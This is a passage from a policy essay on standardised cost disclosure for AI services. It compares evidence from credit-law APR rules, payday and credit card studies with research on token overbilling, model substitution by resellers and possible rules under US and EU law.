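*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and two other published audits against a simulated dishonest seller. In the most permissive case, the seller could overstate hidden reasoning by an average of 1,469 percent undetected, which would turn an honest bill of $100 into about $1,569. Against Wang and colleagues' method, the overstatement reached 247 percent when the auditor relied on the seller's data. Even when the customer could read all the reasoning, the seller could overstate the total by about 51 percent. In each case the seller supplied or influenced the evidence, so the audit could test only whether that evidence was plausible.

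These results show what is possible, not that any company has overcharged anyone. The experiments used public data sets and tested only three audits, so a better audit may exist. In one of the three, the share of fabricated evidence that passed fell from 73 percent to at most 28 percent when the auditor chose its test after the seller had committed its evidence.

Evidence about real bills is scarcer. For *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran the same 25-turn conversation five times on OpenAI's own service and on ten gateways, companies that resell access to several developers' models. For GPT-4o, OpenAI and eight of the gateways charged exactly what their published prices implied. The other two charged 7.6 and 62.8 percent more. For several other models, charges at some gateways differed from the expected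 amount by about 10 to 15 percent.

This is the best evidence of actual overcharging, and it concerns resellers. It is a snapshot of unnamed companies and doesn't show whether the extra charges were deliberate. The researchers calculated the expected cost from each gateway's own token counts, so they could detect a charge that didn't match the price list but not a false count.

A bill can also be correct for the model it names when the customer received a different one. Lin and colleagues trained software to recognise models by their answers. It identified 97 percent of the answers from OpenAI's own GPT-5 service as GPT-5, but only 13 percent of those that one gateway sold under that name. The gateway may have substituted another model, although the software can't prove it.

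A seller that measures usage accurately can still raise the bill by making a model write more than it needs to. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026), by a different team from the one that measured price reversals, tested 15 third-party services for this padding. The researchers sent each service 20 questions twice, once as written and once with a request to set out the reasoning step by step. An ordinary service should write much more the second time, while one that already pads its answers should add less.

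The test flagged seven of the 15 services. In laboratory trials on four open models, it wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of honest services on average. The researchers say that a flag doesn't prove deliberate padding. Six of the seven flagged services scored exactly the minimum for a flag. All seven sold models from the GPT-5 family, while the four services that sold the older GPT-4o mini scored zero, so the test may partly reflect how newer models respond to such a request. Running it on OpenAI's own service would help show whether it does.

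### Test runs and a statistical tolerance

Checking the total cost of finished work is easier than auditing hidden tokens. An inspector could buy the service, run the standard workload and add up the charges. The total would include any padding or false counts, and the inspector wouldn't need to see any reasoning. The inspector would have to buy anonymously, because a seller that recognised the account could treat it better than other accounts.

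The inspector's total would never match the seller's exactly. Rules on packaged food handle a similar problem by having inspectors weigh a sample of packages. The average must be at least the weight on the label, though a single package may fall slightly short. An AI rule could likewise apply its tolerance to an average.

Suppose the inspector reruns the seller's tasks and fails the seller if the average cost is more than 5 percent above the stated one. If costs vary between runs by 29 percent, as in the price-reversal study, and the tasks are similar in size and their costs vary independently, the results would be roughly as follows.

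| Tasks in the test | Honest sellers that fail | Sellers understating by 10 percent that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 78% |
| 100 | 12% | 92% |
| 300 | 2% | 99% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | Almost all |

A 30-task test would fail one honest seller in four, but 300 tasks would be enough for most purposes. Agents would need longer tests because their costs vary more. If the variation doubles, the test needs four times as many tasks.

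This tolerance of $5 in $100 is far looser than the one for loans, which is about 70 cents in $100, but it is still tight enough to tell some close offers apart. In the earlier comparison at 300 tasks a month, A cost $336 a year and B cost $360. If A had understated its cost by the full 5 percent, its true cost would be about $353, still less than B's.

A seller could understate every figure by 3 or 4 percent and usually pass each test. Averaging its errors over several tests, as California does with funders' forecasts, would reveal the pattern.

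The refund rule for loans could also apply to AI services. If a seller stated 10 cents a task and the inspector measured 12, the seller would owe $72 for a year to a customer with 300 tasks a month. Basing the refund on the test rather than on each customer's bills would avoid arguments about whether that customer's work was unusually hard.

### A median and a high-end figure

Customers can't tell from an average how much an expensive month could cost. They could tell from a median and a high-end figure, provided that both describe the whole bill rather than a single task. Suppose nine tasks in ten cost 4 cents and the tenth costs 40 cents. The median task costs 4 cents, but 100 tasks cost about $7.60, so a seller that multiplied the median by 100 would estimate $4 and understate the bill by almost half.

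For a customer with 100 of these tasks a month, the median monthly bill is $7.60, and about one month in 25 costs more than $9.40. Expensive and cheap runs largely cancel out over a year. The median yearly bill is about $91, and only one year in 20 would cost more than $97. A high-end figure is therefore more useful for a month than for a year, and most useful for a single long agent task, because there are no other runs to offset an expensive one.

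### Fixed versions and itemised bills

A test result applies to one version of a model at one effort setting. The seller would have to keep both unchanged until it publishes a new figure. Otherwise, if an inspector measured a higher cost in June than the seller had stated in March, nobody could tell whether the seller's figure was wrong or the model had changed.

Test purchases can't show whether a particular customer's bill is right. To check that, customers need a bill that lists each request with its model version, effort setting, tokens of each kind, tool charges and prices. They could then redo the arithmetic, which would be enough to catch the kind of gap Lin and colleagues found at two gateways.

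*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that goes further. The seller signs a receipt for each request and fixes the price list before the model runs. An auditor matches the receipts to the requests one by one and recalculates the total. Matching is needed because a bill can add up correctly and still charge for one request twice while omitting another. In tests with five models, the system added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, and the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts to cheat it.

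A signature alone doesn't show that the seller counted the hidden tokens correctly. To verify the count, the prototype relies on either protected hardware that certifies what the model computed or a mathematical proof that the seller can produce if audited. Hoque and colleagues also recommend tying the count to the computation, but they note that the cost of doing so at scale is unresolved and that customers would have to trust the hardware makers.

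## Whether standard cost disclosure changes what buyers pay

Disclosing an accurate cost lowers what buyers pay only if enough of them act on it, or if sellers expect them to. Most of the evidence comes from credit, because American lenders have had to state an APR since July 1969. The original law is hard to evaluate because it covered nearly all consumer lenders at once, which left no similar group of borrowers for comparison. Researchers have learned more from narrower changes, such as a redesigned form, weaker enforcement or a new message on an envelope.

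### Knowing the rate and shopping for it

Fifteen months after the rules took effect, a national commission classified between a third and a half of borrowers in the general market as aware of APRs. Durkin reports that the share had risen by 1977. In a national survey that year, 62 percent of consumers named the interest rate first when asked which terms of a car loan mattered most.

Far fewer people compared lenders. In both 1977 and 1981, about a quarter of people with instalment loans had looked for information about other lenders or terms before borrowing, and the share reached about a third in the 1990s. Most of those who looked wanted a percentage rate, and about nine in ten found the information they wanted.

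These surveys show that people who want to compare loans can do so, which is part of what Congress intended. They don't show that the law is the reason they can, since financial education may also have improved, as Durkin acknowledges. The surveys also rely on what people said they did, and none measured whether shoppers paid less.

People can also find a loan's APR and still not know which loan is less expensive. In late 2005, Federal Trade Commission economists Lacko and Pappalardo gave 819 recent mortgage customers the papers for two invented loans and asked about the costs. Half saw the standard forms and half saw a redesigned three-page version. In *Improving Consumer Mortgage Disclosures* (2007), they reported that 80 percent of those who saw the standard forms could identify the APR, but only 63 percent could say which loan was less expensive.

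The redesigned form raised the average share of correct answers from 61 to 80 percent, and the share of customers who identified the cheaper loan from 63 to 76 percent. It helped most with complicated loans, and it helped customers of subprime lenders about as much as others. This is good evidence that a form's design affects how well people understand a loan, but the customers were answering questions about loans that were not their own. The economists also interviewed 36 recent borrowers about their own mortgages, and some had misunderstood what they signed despite spending considerable time comparing offers.

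Credit card disclosures have similar problems. Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *For many borrowers, Truth in Lending Act disclosures aren't enough* describes a survey in which people read card terms on smartphones and other computers. More than half scored below 65 percent when tested on them.

### Who paid more when enforcement weakened

Stango and Zinman's *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation, and Market Outcomes* (2011) comes closest to measuring an effect on prices. It uses a change in how strictly the United States enforced the Truth in Lending Act. The working paper, *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes* (2007), describes the method in detail.

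A national survey in 1983 asked households to imagine paying for $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments. It asked how much they expected to repay in total and then what interest rate that implied. Someone who answered $1,200 and 20 percent had divided $200 by $1,000, but the APR on those payments is 35 percent. Over 98 percent of respondents understated the rate implied by their own answer, typically by about 25 percentage points. A lender who advertises only a low monthly payment can take advantage of this mistake.

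Stango and Zinman sorted the households into five groups by the size of their error, then examined about 3,100 of their actual car loans and other short-term loans. Federal agencies examined banks regularly throughout the period, while finance companies had more to fear from private lawsuits. Borrowers had filed over 17,000 of these in federal courts between 1969 and 1980. In April 1981 a reform reduced the penalties and made it harder to sue, which weakened enforcement much more for finance companies than for banks.

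After the reform, households that made larger errors paid roughly 3 to 4 percentage points more at finance companies than those that made the smallest errors. The gap was not significant at banks, or at finance companies before 1981. A four-year, $5,000 car loan costs about $10 a month more at 18 percent than at 14 percent, or about $490 in all.

The comparison is fairly convincing because many households had several loans, so the researchers could compare what the same household paid different lenders. But the estimates are imprecise. In the main test, only three of the five gaps were significant even at the 10 percent level, and some other versions of the test gave weaker results.

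However, according to the 2011 article, the cost of complying with the Act seems to have raised interest rates for everyone, so the net effect on rates is ambiguous. Disclosure may therefore have protected people who are bad at estimating interest without making loans cheaper on average. According to the working paper, Shaffer also concluded in a 1999 study that mandatory disclosure had not changed credit card rates.

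### Messages at the payday counter

Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tested disclosure on people who were taking out payday loans. These are small loans due on the borrower's next payday, usually for a fee of $15 to $17 per $100. Staff at 77 shops of a national chain handed over the cash in envelopes. The researchers printed messages on some of the envelopes, choosing the message at random for each shop and day. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, gives the number of participants as 1,441 in its summary, *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing in the United States*. A quarter of them received the ordinary envelope.

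The lender already disclosed the APR, but many borrowers confused it with the fee per $100 and thought it was 15 percent. The new APR message therefore showed the rate beside more familiar rates.

| Message | Content | Fall in borrowing per pay cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar cost | $300 for three months costs $270 in fees, against $15 on a credit card | $55 (23%) |
| APR | 443 percent, against 16 percent on a credit card and 18 percent on a car loan | $38 (16%) |
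| Renewals | How often people typically renew a payday loan before repaying it | $28 (12%) |

The dollar message also reduced the share of people who borrowed in later pay cycles by 5.9 percentage points, from about 54 to 48 percent. The table shows a larger effect for the dollar message than for the APR message, but the difference could be partly chance because each group had only about 360 people. The result is still encouraging for disclosing an annual-equivalent cost, because the dollar message also added up the cost of a standard purchase, a $300 loan, over a stated period.

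The messages led people to borrow less but did not make loans cheaper. At $15 per $100, borrowing $55 less saves about $8 in fees per pay cycle. The researchers could see loans from only this lender, and some customers may have borrowed elsewhere. *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), on the law blog Credit Slips, notes that the messages did not affect people who borrowed a large share of their income. They may have been unable to borrow less.

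In January 2012, Texas began requiring payday lenders to give customers a similar comparison. Wang and Burke (2022) found in *The effects of disclosure and enforcement on payday lending in Texas* that loan volume fell by 12 percent over the first six months. Around the same time, Austin and Dallas limited loan size relative to the borrower's income and required borrowers to repay the principal in stages. Volume fell by 61 percent in Austin and 44 percent in Dallas. In their working paper, Wang and Burke found no effect on prices from either kind of rule.

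### Disclosure and fee limits on the same cards

The 2009 credit card law allows a more direct comparison between telling customers about a cost and restricting it. The law covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which are very similar. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) compared the two kinds of card from 2008 to 2012, using records of 160 million accounts at the eight largest American banks.

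Monthly statements for consumer credit cards had to show how long repayment would take with only minimum payments, and what monthly payment would clear the debt in 36 months. The share of customers who made the 36-month payment rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3 percent. The estimated saving in interest was at most $57 million a year.

The limits on fees saved customers an estimated $11.9 billion a year, about 200 times as much. People with poor credit scores gained most, at about $58 per account each year. Most of their saving came from over-limit fees, which banks could now charge only with the customer's consent. There was no sign that banks raised interest rates to make up the loss, though the estimates can only rule out an offset of more than 61 percent.

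The result doesn't prove that disclosure is useless. The statement showed people how to repay faster, which many couldn't afford to do, and online customers often had to open a PDF to see it. It also came after customers had chosen the card and run up the debt. The study didn't test the APR, which has a different purpose. Still, the result suggests that legislators who want to protect AI customers from unexpected overage charges should start with the rule on consent.

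### The case against mandatory disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that disclosure rules usually fail because they depend on lawmakers, sellers and buyers all doing difficult jobs well, and at least one of them doesn't. There is evidence from credit on each step of this argument.

Lawmakers have to require only the right information, but they tend to answer each new problem with another disclosure, until nobody can attend to them all. Durkin counted 38 goals that people have proposed for Truth in Lending, and 41 disclosures or rearrangements that various parties requested during the Federal Reserve's 2005 review of its credit card rules. Closed-end loans already come with a payment schedule, the total of payments, and two amounts that add up to that total.

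Sellers then have to present the information honestly and clearly, although some profit from confusion. In Stango and Zinman's study, finance companies appear to have charged confused borrowers more once the companies faced less risk from the courts.

Buyers have the hardest job because they must notice the disclosure, understand it and use it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider stress that many people struggle with reading and numbers, and that most would rather have advice than data because they don't want to study every decision. The low rate of credit shopping and the tiny response to the new card statements fit this view.

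They don't think simpler forms would solve the problem, since a complicated product remains complicated even when its description is short. The redesigned mortgage form is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because it helped most with the most complicated loans. But even with that form, 24 percent of people couldn't identify the cheaper loan.

Disclosure rules are popular because they seem cheap and leave sellers free to set their own terms, so legislators may pass them in place of something more effective. The savings from the card fee limits suggest how much consumers could lose as a result. Still, a weak rule can be worth having if it doesn't displace a stronger one. Bertrand and Morse note that an 11 percent reduction in borrowing is a good return on a cheap policy, though they take no position on whether better disclosure is enough to deal with payday lending.

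### When few buyers read the figure

Defenders of disclosure argue that it can help even buyers who don't read it. The commission that measured awareness in the early 1970s argued that a lender can't tell which customers know the going rate, so it has to offer everyone a price that will keep the well-informed ones.

Suppose an AI seller has 1,000 customers who pay $20 a month and cost $12 each to serve, for a monthly profit of $8,000. If it raises the price to $22 and a quarter of its customers compare prices and leave, it earns $10 on each of the remaining 750, and its profit falls to $7,500. If only a tenth leave, its profit rises to $9,000. In this example, the customers who would leave protect the others from the increase as long as they make up more than a fifth of the total. About a quarter of borrowers looked for other offers in 1977, but not all of them would have switched.

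The argument that careful buyers protect careless ones fails when sellers can treat the two groups differently. The commission limited it to the general market and excluded low-income borrowers, and after 1981 the finance companies seem to have charged more to people who misjudged interest rates. It helps that AI sellers publish one price for each plan. But companies and households buy different plans, so a business that negotiates hard does little to protect someone on a $20 subscription.

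Comparison services can read cost disclosures for buyers who don't want to. They need figures that all sellers calculate in the same way, and a disclosure rule would require those. Hawkins (2016), in *Can Voluntary Price Disclosures Fix Payday Lending?*, doubts that a proposed federal website listing payday loan prices would work, because he expects lenders not to take part and many borrowers not to use it. A law could compel lenders to file their prices, but that would not make borrowers use the site. AI buyers may be easier to reach, since they are already online and companies such as Artificial Analysis publish costs per task.

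Standard figures also help enforcement, whether or not buyers use them. Under the Uniform Small Loan Law, as Fleming explains, lenders had to state the legal maximum rate as well as their own, which made overcharging easier to spot. When the Federal Trade Commission began checking car loan advertisements in 1985, the advertisements alone showed that thousands of finance companies were breaking the rules. Similarly, an official who found an AI plan on sale without a stated yearly cost could act before any customer complained.

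### Companies, software agents and households

Little credit research covers business buyers, because Truth in Lending mostly protects consumers. Companies have stronger reasons than consumers to use a standard figure. The firm with 20 Enterprise seats in the earlier example would pay $14,165 a year, so finding an equally good service for 10 percent less would save it about $1,400, enough to cover several hours of staff time comparing services. The largest buyers could test services on their own work, so medium-sized firms, which spend enough for the savings to matter but can't afford testing, would probably gain most.

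A standard cost figure would help buyers choose a seller but would not determine their bills, because the length of the model's answers would still vary. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which impolite prompts led to longer answers than polite versions of the same prompts. It estimates that this effect could bring OpenAI up to $11 million a month in revenue.

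Software agents that shop on a buyer's behalf could remove one of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections, since a program can read hundreds of offers without getting tired. Sellers would have to publish yearly totals and the price of each additional task in a format that software can process. An agent could then estimate the cost of the buyer's actual use. It should base that estimate on past bills, because the models in Bai and colleagues' study underestimated their own token use. The agent would also have to act in the buyer's interest, which one supplied by an AI company might not do when judging that company's prices.

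Households will probably behave more like the borrowers in the studies. Among the four invented offers, someone with 50 tasks a month could save $180 a year by choosing B over A, which justifies only a few minutes of comparison. Some people would ignore the disclosed figure, as most cardholders ignored the advice on their statements.

There are two reasons to expect a better response than that. Customers would see a yearly cost on an order page before they committed, and most AI subscribers can afford to act on it. The payday messages worked on people whose loans were small relative to their income, who presumably had some choice. A household choosing between AI plans has at least as much choice, because it can always take the smaller plan and upgrade later. Nobody has tested this on AI plans, so it remains a guess.

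### Showing users what they spend

In 2026, the newsletter Science Says reported in *Show the cost of each AI prompt* that people write better prompts and are happier with the results when they know what they are spending. It advised companies that sell AI tools to display the cost of each prompt, but the study behind the report did not test such a display.

Wang and Lee (2026), in *How Costs Influence Preferences for Control in Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, studied the effect of ending free trials of the image generator Midjourney by comparing its users with those of a rival service, BlueWillow, across more than 1.8 million prompts. Users can ask for more random variations of a picture or rewrite the prompt to steer it. Wang and Lee found that after the free trials ended, Midjourney users rewrote prompts more and asked for fewer variations, although some kinds of rewriting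 cost more. They conclude that people wanted more control over the result once each attempt had a cost.

The changes were modest. According to Science Says, users spent 5 percent more time writing prompts and 8 percent less time generating variations. The newsletter also notes that the researchers inferred satisfaction from behaviour, such as enlarging an image, rather than asking users.

Midjourney began charging users who had paid nothing, which is a much bigger change than displaying a charge that already exists. Casual users may also have left, changing who used the service. The study is therefore good evidence that people adjust how they work when they have to pay for AI, but weak evidence about the effect of labels or meters. No published trial appears to have shown some users the cost of each request while hiding it from others who paid the same price. A seller could easily run one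 by showing the cost to a random half of its customers and comparing the two groups' bills and upgrades over several months.

### How a standard figure could do harm

If buyers rely on the figure, sellers will compete on it and may neglect whatever it leaves out, as lenders had reason to shift charges into fees excluded from the APR. An AI seller could lower its cost per task by making the model reason less or give shorter answers. A success rate beside the cost would reveal any resulting drop in quality only on tasks with checkable answers. Sellers would also pass on some of the cost of testing and reporting, as lenders seem to have done with the cost of complying with Truth in Lending.

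Published cost figures can also help sellers avoid competing. A company gains from cutting its price only if it wins customers before its rivals respond, and prompt, comparable figures let rivals respond at once. To encourage competition, Denmark's competition authority began publishing individual firms' prices for ready-mixed concrete in 1993. Prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, as Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard reported in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997).

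The danger is smaller for most AI services because competitors can already look up their list prices. The Danish figures revealed discounts that firms had kept secret, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the price a large company negotiates privately. A rule could avoid the Danish mistake by requiring sellers to publish yearly costs at list prices and to give each business customer the figure for its own contract in private.

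## Who would have to disclose, to whom, and under which law

A rule that has AI sellers publish yearly costs at list prices, but give large companies their own figures in private, treats two kinds of buyer differently. Credit law makes many similar distinctions, including those between consumers and businesses, small and large loans and, in several American states, banks and other lenders. Most of these have rough equivalents in the market for AI services, but some would do harm if applied there.

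### Whose loans the law covers

Section 1603 of the U.S. Code exempts credit that is mainly for business, commercial or agricultural purposes, and all credit to organisations and government agencies. When the borrower is an individual, the lender has to decide the loan's main purpose. The CFPB's *Comment for 1026.3* classifies a loan secured by a mechanic's tools to pay a child's tuition as consumer credit, and a loan to put an office in the borrower's house as business credit.

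Credit cards have a simpler test, based on the account rather than each purchase. The rules cover personal cards but mostly exempt business cards, whatever the holder buys with them. AI sellers would need this test, because someone may use the same $20 plan for homework in the evening and a client's accounts the next morning.

The Act also has an upper limit on loan size, which is $73,400 in 2026 for most loans that aren't secured on property. The limit was $25,000 until July 2011, when it doubled, and it now rises each year with consumer prices.

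The European Union's 2023 directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, and only for credit up to €100,000. It mainly extends the 2008 directive to loans of less than €200 and interest-free credit, so it covers buy-now-pay-later schemes, in which a separate company finances a purchase and the customer repays it over time. Countries may relax some of the advertising and information rules for these loans. The directive does not cover sellers that let customers pay later without involving another company, if they charge nothing for the delay and collect the money within 50 days, or within 14 days for large online sellers.

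The wider scope does little for AI buyers. Someone who pays for a €200 annual AI plan through a buy-now-pay-later company now has the protection of credit law, but only for the loan. The APR may well be zero, and the credit form doesn't have to state how much work the plan covers.

### Small firms as borrowers

Some American states have extended cost disclosure to business borrowers. Alston & Bird's *Commercial Financing Disclosure Requirements and Exemptions* counts eleven, and Vermont's rules take effect in July 2027, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. The maximum size of financing covered ranges from $250,000 in Connecticut to $2.5 million in New York, while Louisiana sets no maximum. Many of the laws exempt banks, as well as firms that make five or fewer deals a year.

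States differ on whether disclosures for business financing must include an annual rate. California and New York require an estimated APR, but Louisiana does not (Mayer Brown 2025). Kansas requires dollar amounts, including what the business receives, the total it will pay and the cost of the financing. The Kansas form is the closer precedent for an AI rule, since an annual-equivalent cost is also a dollar amount.

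Ballard Spahr's *The "Consumerization" of Small Business Lending* (2026) summarises the case for these laws. Many small businesses are one person without finance or legal staff, so their owners are closer to consumers than to corporations. When California defended its rules before the Ninth Circuit, it cited a Federal Reserve study in which small businesses struggled to compare financial products, and presented funders' contracts that used different terms and formats.

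Opponents say small firms will pay for the disclosures. Bloomberg Law's *State Lending Disclosure Laws Stem Capital Flow to Small Business* argues the laws reduce the supply of credit. Small lenders have to spread the cost of complying over fewer loans, and each state has its own form. The laws are also meant to let borrowers compare offers, but they exempt banks, so a café owner in California choosing between a bank loan and a cash advance may see an estimated APR only for the advance.

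Neither side has much evidence about what happened after the laws took effect. Ballard Spahr advises lenders, and its summary comes from a conversation with the Responsible Business Lending Coalition, which campaigned for disclosure. The Bloomberg Law commentary was written before New York's law took effect, so it was largely a prediction.

The case for including business buyers is probably stronger for AI services than for credit, partly because companies often don't know what they are spending on AI. In a KPMG survey cited by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, only 26 percent of companies had a comprehensive view of their AI costs, while 22 percent had no view at all or learned the cost from the bill. Extending the rule to business buyers would also cost AI sellers less than it would cost lenders. A lender has to calculate an APR for each borrower, so covering more borrowers means more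 calculations. An AI seller would calculate one set of figures for each plan and publish them.

### Which AI buyers would get a figure

The simplest rule would therefore cover every plan on sale to the public at a published price, whoever buys it, so sellers would not have to ask whether a customer was a consumer. The figure would still take different forms for different buyers.

| Buyer | Who calculates the figure | What the buyer receives |
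|---|---|---|
| Household with a subscription | The company that bills it | Yearly cost at each standard level of use, with tax |
| Small firm with seats or a metered plan | The company that bills it | Yearly cost without reclaimable tax, and last year's work repriced at renewal |
| Software company buying tokens through an interface | The company that sells the tokens | Cost per standard task and the quantities behind it |
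| Customer of a reseller | The reseller, from the model maker's quantities and its own prices | The same as a household or small firm |
| Large company with a negotiated contract | The seller, on request | A private figure for its own contract |
| Anyone running a free model on rented hardware | The buyer | No compulsory figure |

A yearly cost for a few hundred office tasks is of little use to a software company whose product answers a million customers' questions. The company needs the cost of one task and the number of tokens and searches it uses, which it can multiply by its own volume. It may then have to disclose a cost to its own customers. If it pays 2 cents a task for tokens and sells a $15 monthly plan that covers 200 tasks, a customer who uses them all costs the company $48 a year and pays it $180.

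California's credit law already has a rule for companies in a similar position to AI resellers. When a bank makes a business loan through an online partner, the partner has to give the borrower the disclosures even though the bank is exempt. Making the company that deals with the customer responsible would also make sense for AI services, because only that company knows the final price.

Nobody can state the cost of a free model that the buyer runs. The developer who released it collects no money, and the company that rents out the hardware doesn't know how the buyer will use it. For example, a processor that costs $2 an hour and generates 1,000 output tokens a second produces a million tokens for 56 cents if it is always busy, but for $2.22 if it is busy a quarter of the time. A company that hosts the same model and sells access to it does set a price, so it should have to disclose like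 any other seller.

If the law exempted negotiated contracts, a seller could avoid disclosure by offering every business a token discount and calling the result a private contract. Covering all contracts below a certain size, negotiated or not, would prevent this. With a limit of $100,000 a year, the rule would cover a firm with up to 33 programmers if it spent $3,000 a year on Claude Code for each, the top of Anthropic's average range. The limit would need frequent revision, and consumer prices would be a poor guide. The Truth in Lending limit, which is adjusted for consumer prices, rose by about 2 percent for 2026, while the average cost of Claude Code per programmer more than doubled in a year.

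### Price law that already applies to AI

The EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 already requires a company selling online to tell consumers the full price, including tax, before the contract. For a subscription, this includes the total cost per billing period. If the seller cannot reasonably calculate the price in advance, it may instead explain how it will do so. An AI company can therefore probably comply by stating a monthly fee and its token prices. The 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices also forbids sellers from misleading consumers, including by leaving out important information. Neither directive sets a standard workload for quoting prices, so two sellers can both comply without giving a buyer any way to compare them.

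The United States has no general rule of this kind. The Federal Trade Commission's rule against hidden fees, which took effect in 2025, covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging. According to Elliott (2026), in *The price on your screen is fiction*, the original proposal would also have covered restaurants, food delivery and car rental. A hotel must now include its resort fee in the advertised price, but car rental companies and companies selling AI have no such duty.

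Two broader powers do reach AI sellers. Baker McKenzie's *United States FTC proposes enforcement framework for personalized pricing* (2026) describes the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which forbids charging for a subscription without the customer's informed consent and requires the seller to disclose all material terms clearly before taking payment details. Overage charges are surely a material term, so a company that hid them would risk violating the Act. The FTC can also act against deceptive practices, and Ballard Spahr reports that the agency has shown interest in using this power to protect small businesses.

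Sellers B and D in the earlier comparison illustrate the limits of the law on deception. D's tokens cost half as much as B's, but its tasks cost 60 percent more. The FTC would have a good case if D advertised itself as "half the price of B", but a much harder one if D stated only its correct price of $5 per million tokens. The FTC could argue that a partial truth is deceptive, and it recently quoted a 1950 court decision to that effect, but it would have to prove this against each seller. It also could not make the whole industry use one method of calculation by suing individual companies.

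American securities law can require companies to disclose what they spend on tokens, but the disclosure is meant for investors. Under Item 303 of Regulation S-K, a listed company has to explain material changes in its expenses and any known trends likely to affect its results. Troutman Pepper Locke advises companies that they may now have to disclose AI bills under this rule, since some firms have reportedly used up a year's AI budget in three months. The reporting company is usually the buyer, and it reports a total for its whole workforce after spending the money, so a rival firm could not use the report to learn which AI service was cheaper.

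### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 countries. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that direct application would let the Commission itself pursue large cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the regulation would cover any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever it is based. It would therefore bind American AI companies that target those consumers.

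Several of the proposal's provisions would help AI subscribers. A free trial could become a paid plan only if the customer actively accepted, sellers would have to send reminders before renewals, and customers could cancel online. Reminders alone would not have solved the problem alleged in the Australian case against Microsoft, where the emails gave the right price but left out the cheaper plan. The proposal also bans pre-ticked add-ons. Overage that is on from the start looks similar, though it is unclear whether the ban would cover it. The ban would not cover Microsoft's planned default for Copilot Business in any case, because the proposal protects only consumers.

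Article 14 comes closest to AI pricing. It would require traders to show the real-money value of anything they price in a virtual currency that customers buy. The drafters seem to have had games in mind, and whether prepaid AI credits count will depend on the final definition. If they do, an app that sells 100 credits for €10 and charges 40 credits for a video would have to show €4 beside it. This would help someone buying one video, but it wouldn't show the cost of a year's work or whether a rival's €3 video was as long.

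None of the main provisions listed in EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026) would make sellers calculate the cost of a common pattern of use. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposed rules, which would apply 12 months after entering into force and so are unlikely to bind anyone before late 2028.

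### Standards for AI products

No bill, regulator's statement or industry standard appears to apply the APR disclosure model to AI prices. The closest proposals cover other parts of the problem.

Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, has published principles for AI products that offer financial services. Under them, a company should disclose all fees, including variable and conditional ones, before the user creates an account. The product should also show any transaction fee and get the user's approval before it carries out a prompt or task. The principles don't cover AI services in general or define a common workload. The approval rule would also be hard to apply to token charges, because neither people nor models can predict well how many tokens a task will use. A seller could instead ask permission to spend up to a stated maximum. The Digital Fairness Act would similarly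 require sellers using online ticket queues to show the highest possible price as well as the current one.

The other candidate is FOCUS, which the FinOps Foundation, an industry body, publishes as a common format for cloud computing and software bills. It gives each kind of charge a standard name and separates the cost at list prices from the amount billed, so a company that buys from several AI sellers can put all its bills in one table. This would be very useful for the itemised bills and yearly repricing described earlier. But the format records what a customer has already bought, and it doesn't make a million tokens from one seller equivalent to a million from another.

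### Statute, agency rule or voluntary standard

Congress required the APR, the appliance label and the broadband label. A statute can bind every seller and give buyers a remedy, but it is slow to pass and to amend. Truth in Lending took eight years from Douglas's first bill to the President's signature, and AI sellers change their prices within months. The EU's credit directive solves part of this problem by fixing the equation for the APR but letting the Commission add assumptions without new legislation. An AI statute could similarly define which charges count and leave the standard tasks and levels of use to a regulator.

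American sellers might challenge such a statute as compelled speech. The test the Ninth Circuit applied to California's estimated APR allows a government to require purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not unduly burdensome. The judges thought the estimated APR passed partly because regulators already accepted it as a measure. A yearly cost for a standard AI workload has no such history, and a seller whose model looked expensive would dispute the choice of tasks. But the judges held that information can be uncontroversial without being unanimously accepted, and they did not require the state to prove that the disclosures worked. An AI cost figure published with its assumptions would have a reasonable chance of passing the test.

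A single state could act first, as Massachusetts did before the federal credit law. A state can also refine its rule later, as California has. Since January 2026, business lenders there have had to repeat the APR in certain circumstances and may not use the words "rate" and "interest" deceptively, as Richards (2025) explains in *Starting January 1, 2026, For Commercial Financing offers of $500,000 or less*. An equivalent AI rule would require salespeople to repeat the yearly cost whenever they quote a token price, and would restrict the word "unlimited". However, states could each choose a different workload for calculating the yearly cost, which would defeat the purpose of a common figure.

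An agency could move faster than a legislature if it had the power. The FTC's narrowed fee rule suggests that even a simple requirement to state the full price is hard to impose across the economy. According to InfoLawGroup's *The Price Is Right, Just Not the Same for Everyone*, when the FTC proposed a policy on prices based on personal data in August 2026, it conceded that Congress had not authorised it to ban such prices in all circumstances. Ordering every AI seller to run prescribed tasks would go well beyond requiring an honest price, so the FTC would probably need an instruction from Congress.

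Sellers could adopt a voluntary standard without waiting for a statute. But companies whose products look expensive have the most reason to stay out, and lenders in the 1920s were content to keep defending their own methods. Independent testers can partly fill the gap by testing the products of sellers that don't cooperate. A voluntary scheme would still be worth running before a statute because it would show whether the tasks gave stable results and how much the tests cost.

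### The cost for small sellers

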